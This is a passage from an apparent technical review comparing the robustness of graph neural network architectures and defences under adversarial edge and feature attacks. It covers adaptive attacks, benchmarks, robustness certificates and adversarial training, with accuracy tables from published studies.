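If the early layers shielded a target from distant changes, JK-Net's lead over GCN should have been larger when the attacker changed only the edges of the target's neighbours. Zhang and Zitnik also ran this influencer attack, using five neighbours of each target. JK-Net's lead grew from 0.055 to 0.115 on Cora, but it halved from 0.10 to 0.05 on Citeseer and disappeared on Arxiv, where both models scored 0.545. When Metattack changed 20 per cent of the edges, JK-Net led GCN by 0.037 on Cora and 0.023 on Arxiv, trailed it by 0.027 on Citeseer, and matched it on the protein graph. These results give the shielding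 argument little support, although a two-layer JK-Net has only one early layer that could shield the target.

JK-Net's lead under the direct attack is ambiguous for the same reason as the column network's. Zhang and Zitnik don't say which surrogate model they used, but if it was Nettack's usual linear GCN, JK-Net may have done better only because the edges were chosen to fool a different model. GIN's results are a reason not to read much into such rankings. GIN resisted Zhang and Zitnik's direct attack better than GCN did on every graph, but it was by far the most fragile model under Finkelshtein and colleagues' single-node feature attacks, which were computed for each model.

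### Altering one node in a hundred

JK-Nets did much worse in the feature attacks of Ma and colleagues, who used the random-walk probabilities to choose which nodes to alter. In both of their papers, the attacker altered 1 per cent of the nodes (27 nodes in Cora) and could not alter the best-connected tenth. The attacker made the same change to 2 per cent of the features of every altered node. Both papers used evasion attacks.

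Few nodes changed, but the change to each was large. On Cora, 2 per cent is 28 words, more than an average paper contains.

The next table gives results from Ma and colleagues (2020), who changed each chosen feature by adding or subtracting 1. Each cell shows the accuracy (%) with no attack, then with an attack on randomly chosen nodes, then with an attack on nodes chosen by their method.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
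|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.6 / 81.3 / 78.5 | 75.1 / 71.3 / 65.1 | 85.7 / 82.0 / 77.3 |
| GAT | 87.8 / 72.9 / 58.1 | 76.9 / 70.0 / 58.3 | 85.2 / 73.9 / 58.9 |
| JK-Net, concatenation | 86.2 / 68.8 / 52.7 | 72.9 / 60.8 / 46.6 | 85.8 / 75.9 / 62.1 |
| JK-Net, maximum | 85.8 / 68.8 / 53.3 | 73.2 / 61.7 / 48.2 | 85.7 / 75.4 / 60.6 |

On Cora, the JK-Nets lost about 33 points, while the GCN lost only 7. Even randomly chosen nodes harmed the JK-Nets more than well-chosen ones harmed the GCN. The choice between the two combining rules made little difference.

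In this experiment, Ma and colleagues chose the nodes without using the attacked model, but they used its gradients, averaged over all nodes, to find the important features and the direction in which to change them. They argue that an attacker could usually get such coarse information from knowledge of the subject. To test this, they built two artificial graphs on which the attacker knew a few important features but nothing about the trained model. The attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.6 to 74.0 per cent on one graph and from 85.2 to 77.5 per cent on the other. They didn't report this test for JK-Nets.

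In 2021, Ma and colleagues removed the help by taking the features from 20 GCNs they trained separately. They also made the change ten times as strong, so it no longer corresponds to adding or deleting words. The table has the same format as the previous one and uses their method with uniformly distributed thresholds.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.5 / 77.6 / 68.8 | 75.0 / 69.7 / 60.7 | 85.7 / 79.1 / 69.5 |
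| GAT | 87.7 / 71.5 / 55.9 | 74.8 / 70.8 / 62.4 | 85.2 / 72.8 / 53.7 |
| JK-Net, maximum | 85.9 / 70.5 / 56.5 | 73.0 / 59.0 / 44.4 | 85.7 / 74.7 / 55.6 |

The JK-Net again lost far more accuracy than the GCN, about 29 points to the GCN's 17 on Cora and 29 to its 14 on Citeseer. This can't be because the attack suited the JK-Net better, since the features came from GCNs, a mismatch that should have favoured the JK-Net, as it may have done under Nettack. The ranking also didn't depend on the strictest limit on which nodes the attacker could use. When the attacker had to avoid the best-connected 30 per cent of nodes, accuracy on Cora fell to 62.0 per cent for the JK-Net and 71.7 per cent for the GCN.

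### Depth or design?

The JK-Nets in both papers had seven layers, while the GCNs had two. An altered node could therefore affect predictions up to seven steps away in a JK-Net but only two in a GCN, so the same 27 altered nodes in Cora could affect many more predictions. The JK-Nets might have lost more accuracy for this reason alone, whatever their final layer did.

Depth increases the number of nodes an attacker can reach. With plain averaging, however, the influences on any one node add up to the same total at every depth, so a deeper network mostly spreads influence more thinly. This weaker influence is harmless if the feature change is small, but a large change can still push many distant nodes past their thresholds. The very large changes in these experiments may therefore have been particularly damaging to deep networks.

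The early layers of a JK-Net evidently didn't limit this enough, even though a node more than two steps from every altered paper still has clean outputs in its first two layers. Under the maximum, a large false value in any later layer can replace the clean one, as in the example with two units for v. Under concatenation, the learned weights come from training on clean data, which doesn't train the network to rely less on its later layers.

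GAT complicates the explanation by depth, because it suggests that a shallow network can be as fragile as a deeper one under these attacks. With two layers, GAT lost about as much accuracy as the JK-Net on Cora and PubMed in the 2021 experiments, though not on Citeseer. Attention may have increased the loss by giving extra weight to the altered nodes, since they all carried the same unusual features and a GAT head ranks neighbours the same way for every node.

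Separating the effect of depth from that of design would require running the same feature attack on a two-layer JK-Net, or on a seven-layer GCN without the jumping connections, and neither paper reports such a test. Zhang and Zitnik compared the designs at equal depth, but with edge attacks that were probably fitted to a GCN. The 2020 feature attack came closest to one built for JK-Nets, because it used their gradients to choose which features to change. It didn't use them to choose the nodes, so an attacker who optimised both choices against a JK-Net could do at least as much damage.

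## Comparing architectures under attacks built for each one

Most of the edge attacks described so far used a linear GCN to choose which edges to change, so they may have been poorly suited to the other architectures. An adaptive attack is optimised against the model being tested, which makes it much clearer whether a model that withstands it is robust. Researchers have built adaptive attacks for several defences, but for few undefended architectures.

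### Why a failed attack proves little

A model's robustness at a given budget is its accuracy under the most harmful change the budget allows. Real graphs have too many combinations of changes to test them all, so experimenters measure accuracy under the changes an attack finds. The worst possible change does at least as much harm, so the measured accuracy can be higher than the model's robustness but never lower.

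Adding one node to the five-node example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the new node, y, is in class B, with the value −0.8 and no links, and a defence deletes every edge between nodes whose values differ by more than 1. If an attacker optimises against plain averaging, they link v to w, because that lowers v's final value the most, to −0.188. The defence deletes this edge, so v stays at 0.183 and the model looks safe. If the attacker knows about the defence, they link v to y instead. The values of v and y differ by only 0.9, so the edge survives, and v ends at about −0.013, in class B.

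*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* reports an extreme case in which testing with Nettack alone would have made a GCN look almost immune. On Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages, a single edge change chosen by Nettack made the GCN misclassify 1.9 per cent of the targets, while a single change chosen by PR-BCD, a gradient-based attack, made it misclassify 69.9 per cent.

Transferred attacks still matter in practice because a real attacker rarely knows the model. But they test a model against only one narrow set of changes, so withstanding them doesn't show that its architecture is robust.

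### Seven defences and how to get round them

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by strategy and picked seven, mostly the most cited, to cover the main strategies. They chose the seven before running any experiments and included one that some of the team had helped develop. They then built an attack for each defence.

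| Defence | What it does | How the adaptive attack works |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between papers that share few words | Considers only edges that the filter would keep |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler, low-rank approximation | Favours new edges that largely survive the approximation |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph together with the network | Optimises against several copies trained from different random starts |
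| RGCN | Describes each node by means and variances, and reduces the weight of features with high variance | Follows the model's own gradients |
| GNNGuard | Removes or reweights edges according to similarity | Lets gradients through the step that removes edges |
| GRAND | Trains on copies of the data in which random nodes have lost their features | Keeps the random choices fixed and starts from changes found for ProGNN |
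| Soft-Median-GDC | Adds graph diffusion and replaces the weighted mean with a robust aggregate | Computes distances to all nodes, so that every possible edge has a gradient |

Jin and colleagues, whose comparison of GCN and GAT appeared in the section on attention, developed the ProGNN defence. Soft-Median-GDC uses the Soft Median, a later method related to the soft medoid. The Soft Median gives each neighbour a weight that falls exponentially with its distance from the neighbourhood's median.

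GNNGuard, by Zhang and Zitnik, is the closest of the seven to an attention network, but it follows a fixed rule instead of learning its scores. In their published code, each layer works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the current representations of the two nodes on every edge, and remove the edge if it is below 0.1.
2. Divide each remaining similarity by the total for the node, so that its neighbours' weights add up to 1.
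3. Link each node to itself with weight 1/(1 + d), where d is its number of remaining neighbours, and apply the exponential function to all the weights.
4. Mix the result with the previous layer's weights, in a learned proportion.

A GCN layer then uses these weights in place of its adjacency matrix. The exponential in step 3 turns weights between 0 and 1 into weights between 1 and about 2.7. After this step, the most similar of a node's surviving neighbours therefore counts less than three times as much as the least similar one. Most of the protection has to come from the cut in step 1, and if an attacker finds harmful neighbours above the cut, the later steps do little to limit their influence.

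The cut also makes GNNGuard look safer than it is under a simple gradient attack. An edge that the filter removes has a gradient of zero, which wrongly suggests that nothing near it can do harm. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore compute gradients as if the cut were absent. They also raise a constant in a denominator from 0.000001 to 0.01, because dividing by very small numbers made the gradients unstable. They use these changes only to search for harmful edges, then test the resulting graph on the complete defence.

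Attacks on the whole test set mainly use projected gradient descent, which gives every possible edge change a probability and adjusts these probabilities along the gradient. After each step, it scales them back so that the expected number of changes stays within the budget. Finally, it draws 100 graphs from these probabilities and keeps the most harmful one. Unlike Metattack's greedy search, it can reverse an early decision. A poisoning version computes gradients through the training process, as Metattack does.

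The attacker's choice of loss also matters. Maximising the usual training loss wastes changes on nodes the model already misclassifies, because the loss keeps growing as their margins become more negative. Mujkanovic and colleagues use the hyperbolic tangent of the margin, which levels off, so pushing such a node further gains the attacker almost nothing.

For single targets, their most effective method tries every possible edge change at the target and its neighbours on the real model, makes the most damaging one, and repeats. It needs no surrogate or gradients, so it adapts to any architecture, but the computation required grows with the number of nodes, the target's degree and the budget.

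Some of the defences took little time to break. A first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to develop, and one on SVD-GCN took about three days.

### How much of the protection survived

The experiments used Cora-ML and Citeseer. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned most of the defences, as well as a plain GCN, to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy. They considered both evasion and poisoning. For every budget, they kept the strongest result from all their attacks, including those they had built for other defences.

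To summarise attacks on the whole test set in a single score, they used a classifier that ignores the edges. A perceptron has the same accuracy however many edges an attacker changes, so once a graph network falls below it, the defender would do better to throw the graph away. The score is

∫ (accuracy at budget b − perceptron's accuracy) db

from a budget of zero up to the budget at which the two accuracies meet. They scale it so that a perceptron gets 0 and a model that never errs gets 100 per cent. For single targets, they used the area under the whole curve.

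Replacing transferred attacks with adaptive ones lowered these scores by 40 per cent on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than the plain GCN, and most of the others did about as well. Only GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, and it was smaller than originally reported. With 2 per cent of the edges changed, SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML was already below 24 per cent.

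If anything, the comparison favours the defences, because many researchers have spent years improving attacks on GCN, while each adaptive attack here was one team's first attempt. The defences may therefore be even less robust than they appear here.

Each defence also had its own weakness. The strongest attacks on SVD-GCN connected nodes that already had very many links, while deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC. Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested attacks built for one model on the others, and in 15 of 16 cases the attack built for a model damaged it most. They recommend their collection of altered graphs as a quick first test for new defences, but warn that SVD-GCN would have partly passed without the graphs built to attack it.

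None of the seven is a GAT, a JK-Net or a column network, so the study doesn't measure how much of those architectures' apparent robustness is due to attacks that weren't designed for them. It does weaken the case that they are robust, because an informed attacker got round even GNNGuard's explicit rule against dissimilar neighbours, and training on clean data doesn't push a GAT to learn such a rule. Most of the evidence from adaptive attacks on undefended architectures still comes from the single-node feature attacks and the attacks on graph transformers.

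### One poisoned graph for eight architectures

In *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained eight undefended architectures on the same poisoned graphs. ChebNet, an older relative of GCN, uses a more complex filter, and SGC is a GCN without nonlinearities. AirGNN resembles APPNP but adjusts how much of its own features each node keeps. The table shows accuracy (%) before and after Metattack changed 5 per cent of the edges. Amazon Photo links products that customers often buy together.

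| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Amazon Photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 73.5 → 69.7 | 67.1 → 61.7 | 87.0 → 74.1 |
| SGC | 72.3 → 67.5 | 67.0 → 60.2 | 91.6 → 78.3 |
| ChebNet | 59.3 → 54.1 | 53.0 → 52.2 | 49.2 → 40.1 |
| GAT | 75.5 → 70.0 | 67.2 → 63.6 | 91.7 → 85.9 |
| GraphSAGE | 66.2 → 63.3 | 64.7 → 59.6 | 65.1 → 55.2 |
| GIN | 70.2 → 65.3 | 63.7 → 57.9 | 29.6 → 28.3 |
| APPNP | 76.2 → 70.8 | 68.5 → 64.4 | 92.1 → 87.4 |
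| AirGNN | 76.6 → 71.9 | 69.7 → 66.2 | 87.5 → 81.6 |

Wu and colleagues rank the models by their accuracy after the attack, and conclude that APPNP and AirGNN are robust while GraphSAGE and GIN are highly vulnerable. On Cora, this ranking is mostly the same as the one before the attack. GraphSAGE lost the least accuracy there, 2.9 points, while GAT lost 5.5 and APPNP 5.4. GIN's accuracy on the clean Amazon Photo graph was 29.6 per cent, which suggests that it had barely learned the task, so its small loss is not evidence of robustness. The evidence that APPNP and GAT are robust is stronger on Amazon Photo, where they lost 4.7 and 5.8 points and GCN lost 12.9.

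Wu and colleagues say that all eight models faced an identical attack, but not which model they computed Metattack on. One set of changes can't be adapted to eight models, so at least seven of the results measure transfer. Their Nettack results also measure transfer, since they describe the usual linear GCN as the surrogate. With two changes per target, GAT correctly classified 81.6 per cent of the targets on Cora and GCN 65.6 per cent. When Zhang and Zitnik gave Nettack a budget equal to the target's degree, the two models scored almost the same.

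The study also compares transferred attacks with attacks computed on the target model itself. Its measure is

(accuracy under the transferred attack − accuracy under the model's own attack) / accuracy under the model's own attack

A value of zero means that the transferred attack was as harmful as one fitted to the target model, and a high value means that it was much weaker. GAT and APPNP had the highest values as targets. For these two models, a transferred attack most understates the damage that a fitted attack can do, so a ranking based on transfer favours them. Wu and colleagues instead take the high values as further evidence that the two models are robust.

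However, an attack computed on the model under test isn't always the strongest one. For GCNs of two, three and four layers, changes computed on a shallower network damaged a deeper one more than changes computed on the deeper network itself. The attack on the deeper network had evidently missed these more damaging changes. This is why Mujkanovic and colleagues kept the strongest result from many attacks.

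### The 2026 benchmark

In a 2026 benchmark, Ngo, Alom and colleagues tested how much published results depend on how researchers run experiments. The benchmark covers seven attacks, six graphs and more than 453,000 training runs. It includes a range of defences and four undefended architectures: GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA, which combines several kinds of aggregation. For each data split, Ngo and colleagues chose each model's settings by its accuracy on clean validation nodes, whereas many earlier studies had used fixed settings. For one attack on GIN, the share of misclassified targets differed by an average of 15 percentage points between fixed and chosen settings.

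The benchmark also uses a different selection of targets from Zügner and colleagues, who picked theirs by margin and at random. It has 50 targets per run, all correctly classified before the attack. Ten are the nodes with the most links, and ten are those with the fewest. The attacker can make one to five edge changes.

The next table gives the share of targets (%) misclassified after one change, under whichever of the seven attacks did the most damage.

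| Graph | GCN, evasion | GCN, poisoning | GNNGuard, evasion | GNNGuard, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 32.1 | 33.5 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| Citeseer | 34.5 | 36.4 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| PubMed | 35.9 | 35.6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Changing one edge fooled the GCN on about a third of the targets, compared with about 80 per cent of nodes on Cora in the exhaustive one-edge test. The benchmark's targets include many well-connected and confidently classified nodes, which probably explains part of the difference. The rest may be because most of these attacks chose their edge using a surrogate model instead of trying every edge on the GCN itself.

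Well-connected nodes were hard to attack. The attacks made the undefended models misclassify only 5 to 28 per cent of them, averaged over the models and the three citation graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues had found that targets with one link and targets with five were equally easy to attack, but they allowed one change for the first and five for the second. The two results agree because the number of changes needed grows roughly in proportion to a node's links, so a node with many links is safe from an attacker who can change only a few.

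GNNGuard was the best defence on the citation graphs, although an adaptive attack had removed most of its advantage four years earlier. The benchmark's attackers don't know which model or defence they face. Ngo and colleagues consider this the realistic case and exclude attacks designed to defeat a particular defence. They also ran PR-BCD directly against the defended models, but the results differed only marginally from those with a fixed surrogate. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, where the damage came from finding and removing whatever blocked the gradients. Without that step, a standard gradient attack run directly on a defended model can be nearly as weak as a transferred one.

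On Chameleon, GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of exactly zero under every attack because its filter had deleted all the edges, most of which joined pages of different classes. A perceptron would have been equally immune, since it doesn't use edges.

How the undefended models compare again depends on how well the surrogate matches the target. PR-BCD, with a GCN as its surrogate, beat Nettack against GCN in 10 of 15 settings on the citation graphs, but against GIN, GraphSAGE and PNA it did not outperform even a basic gradient attack. GraphSAGE was the most robust of the four models on these graphs. When Nettack poisoned the data, GraphSAGE misclassified 48.0 per cent of the targets on average, compared with 53.4 to 57.4 per cent for the other three. This result agrees with the certificates of Zhu and colleagues, which also favoured GraphSAGE over GCN, but conflicts with the description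 of GraphSAGE as highly vulnerable in the 2024 comparison.

Surprisingly, a crude baseline was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 evasion settings with a defended model. It chooses edges by the degrees and features of the nodes, without using gradients or a surrogate model. An attack optimised against the wrong model can evidently be less effective than a simple heuristic.

### What changes on larger graphs

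OGBN-Arxiv has about 169,000 papers and so more than 14 billion possible edges, too many for an attack that stores a value for each one. Geisler and colleagues developed PR-BCD to solve this problem in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*. At each step it searches only a random block of possible edges, keeps those that look harmful, and replaces the rest with a new random sample. Its memory use therefore depends on the size of the block, not the square of the number of nodes. Because it uses gradients, it can also attack any differentiable defence directly.

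Mujkanovic and colleagues used it on OGBN-Arxiv with a block of one million edges, less than 0.01 per cent of all possible edges. They tested a GCN that deletes edges between papers with dissimilar features. Deleting these edges gave some protection against a transferred attack, but under the adaptive attack the model did slightly worse than a plain GCN. This result comes from a single training run, but it matches the pattern on the small graphs.

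In the 2026 benchmark, only three of the seven attacks finished on this graph within 120 hours, and only against GCN and GraphSAGE. One was SGA, which works on a small part of the graph around the target. With five edge changes at test time, SGA made GCN misclassify 58.7 per cent of the targets and GraphSAGE 71.3 per cent. PR-BCD, with its GCN surrogate, had more success against GCN, at 39.3 per cent, than against GraphSAGE, at 28.0 per cent. Which of the two architectures looks more robust on this graph therefore depends on the attack.

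### What certificates guarantee

An attack gives an upper limit on a model's robustness, while a certificate gives a lower limit. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) derives a certificate that applies to any classifier and tests it on GCN and GAT. Like the earlier certificates, it relies on a vote by the original (base) network over noisy copies of the graph. In each copy, every possible link of the target keeps its state with probability β and switches with probability 1 − β.

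The guarantee rests on how little one change can alter the mixture of noisy copies. Take β = 0.7, the default setting, and an attacker who changes one link. In noisy copies of the clean graph, that link is in its original state 70 per cent of the time. In noisy copies of the attacked graph, it is in that state 30 per cent of the time. The worst possible base network would give its correct votes mainly when the link is in its original state. If the correct class gets a share p of the votes on the clean graph, and p is at least 0.7, its share after the attack is still at least

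0.3 + (p − 0.7) × 0.7 / 0.3

This is above one half whenever p exceeds about 0.79, so a single edge change can't overturn a class that wins more than about 79 per cent of the votes on the clean graph. Guaranteeing the result against more changes requires a larger share. Wang and colleagues prove that this calculation is the best possible if nothing is known about the base network.

For 55 per cent of the test papers in Cora, the smoothed GCN with 50,000 noisy copies predicted the correct class and provably would still do so after any five changes to the target paper's links. This certified accuracy was 50 per cent for 10 changes and 49 per cent for 15.

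These guarantees cover far more changes than the certificates for the soft medoid or GraphSAGE, which averaged less than one added edge, but the noise explains much of that. A paper on Cora with four citations has about 2,700 possible links. Switching each with probability 0.3 gives it some 810 false links and leaves about three of the real ones, so the vote can make very little use of the paper's own citations. At β = 0.5 the links are pure chance, and Wang and colleagues found that certified accuracy then no longer depended on the number of changes. With a similar number of labels, Kipf and Welling's perceptron classified 55.1 per cent of test papers on Cora correctly and is immune to any number of edge changes. The certificate for five changes therefore guarantees about as much as one would get by ignoring the graph. (Wang and colleagues tested only 100 papers, so small differences don't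 matter.)

With GAT, as with GCN, more noise gave stronger guarantees but lower accuracy on the clean graph. Other certificates for graphs avoid some of this accuracy loss by using different probabilities for adding and deleting links, so that false links don't far outnumber the real ones.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training changes how a network learns and can leave its architecture as it is. At each step the defender attacks the current model and then trains it on the altered graph. The aim is to find the weights θ that solve

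minimum over θ of ( maximum over allowed graphs of the training loss )

Early studies reported that adversarial training made GCNs more robust, but their GCNs also trained on labels for the test nodes that had been guessed from the clean graph. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch and colleagues trained GCNs on Cora with and without adversarial training and the guessed labels, and found that most of the gain came from the labels. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and using it alone could make the GCN less robust.

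The 2024 comparison by Wu and colleagues also found limited gains for GCN when they added altered examples to the training data in increasing proportions. At the best proportion, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.1 per cent on Citeseer, but only from 68.7 to 69.1 per cent on Cora. With 10 per cent altered examples, accuracy on Cora, PubMed and Amazon Photo was lower than with none.

Gosch and colleagues argue that a GCN gains little because its averaging is fixed. Training can change the learned matrices but not how much each distance in the graph counts. They therefore used GPR-GNN, which computes

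γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … + γ_K Â^K H

where H holds a first set of class scores from each node's own features and Â is the scaled adjacency matrix. Training sets the coefficients γ as well as the weights behind H. A perceptron corresponds to γ₀ = 1 with all the others at zero. In the five-node example, after the link to w, v has the value 0.1 before averaging, −0.2 after one round and −0.188 after two. Coefficients of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 give about 0.012, which keeps v in class A.

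One study tested models on nodes outside the training graph, using a new attack that targets many nodes at once and limits both the changes around each node and the total. On Cora-ML, adversarial training made the model about four times as robust as standard training did, measured by the fall in accuracy under attack.

This gain depends on both adversarial training and the architecture. With ordinary training, GPR-GNN was hardly better than GCN under Nettack in Zhu and colleagues' experiments on Cora, and adversarial training did little for GCN. The results for graph transformers fit the same pattern.

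All of this concerns evasion attacks. Adversarial training starts from a clean graph, which the victim of a poisoning attack doesn't have. Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of their study partly because training on variations of an already poisoned graph might reinforce the attack.
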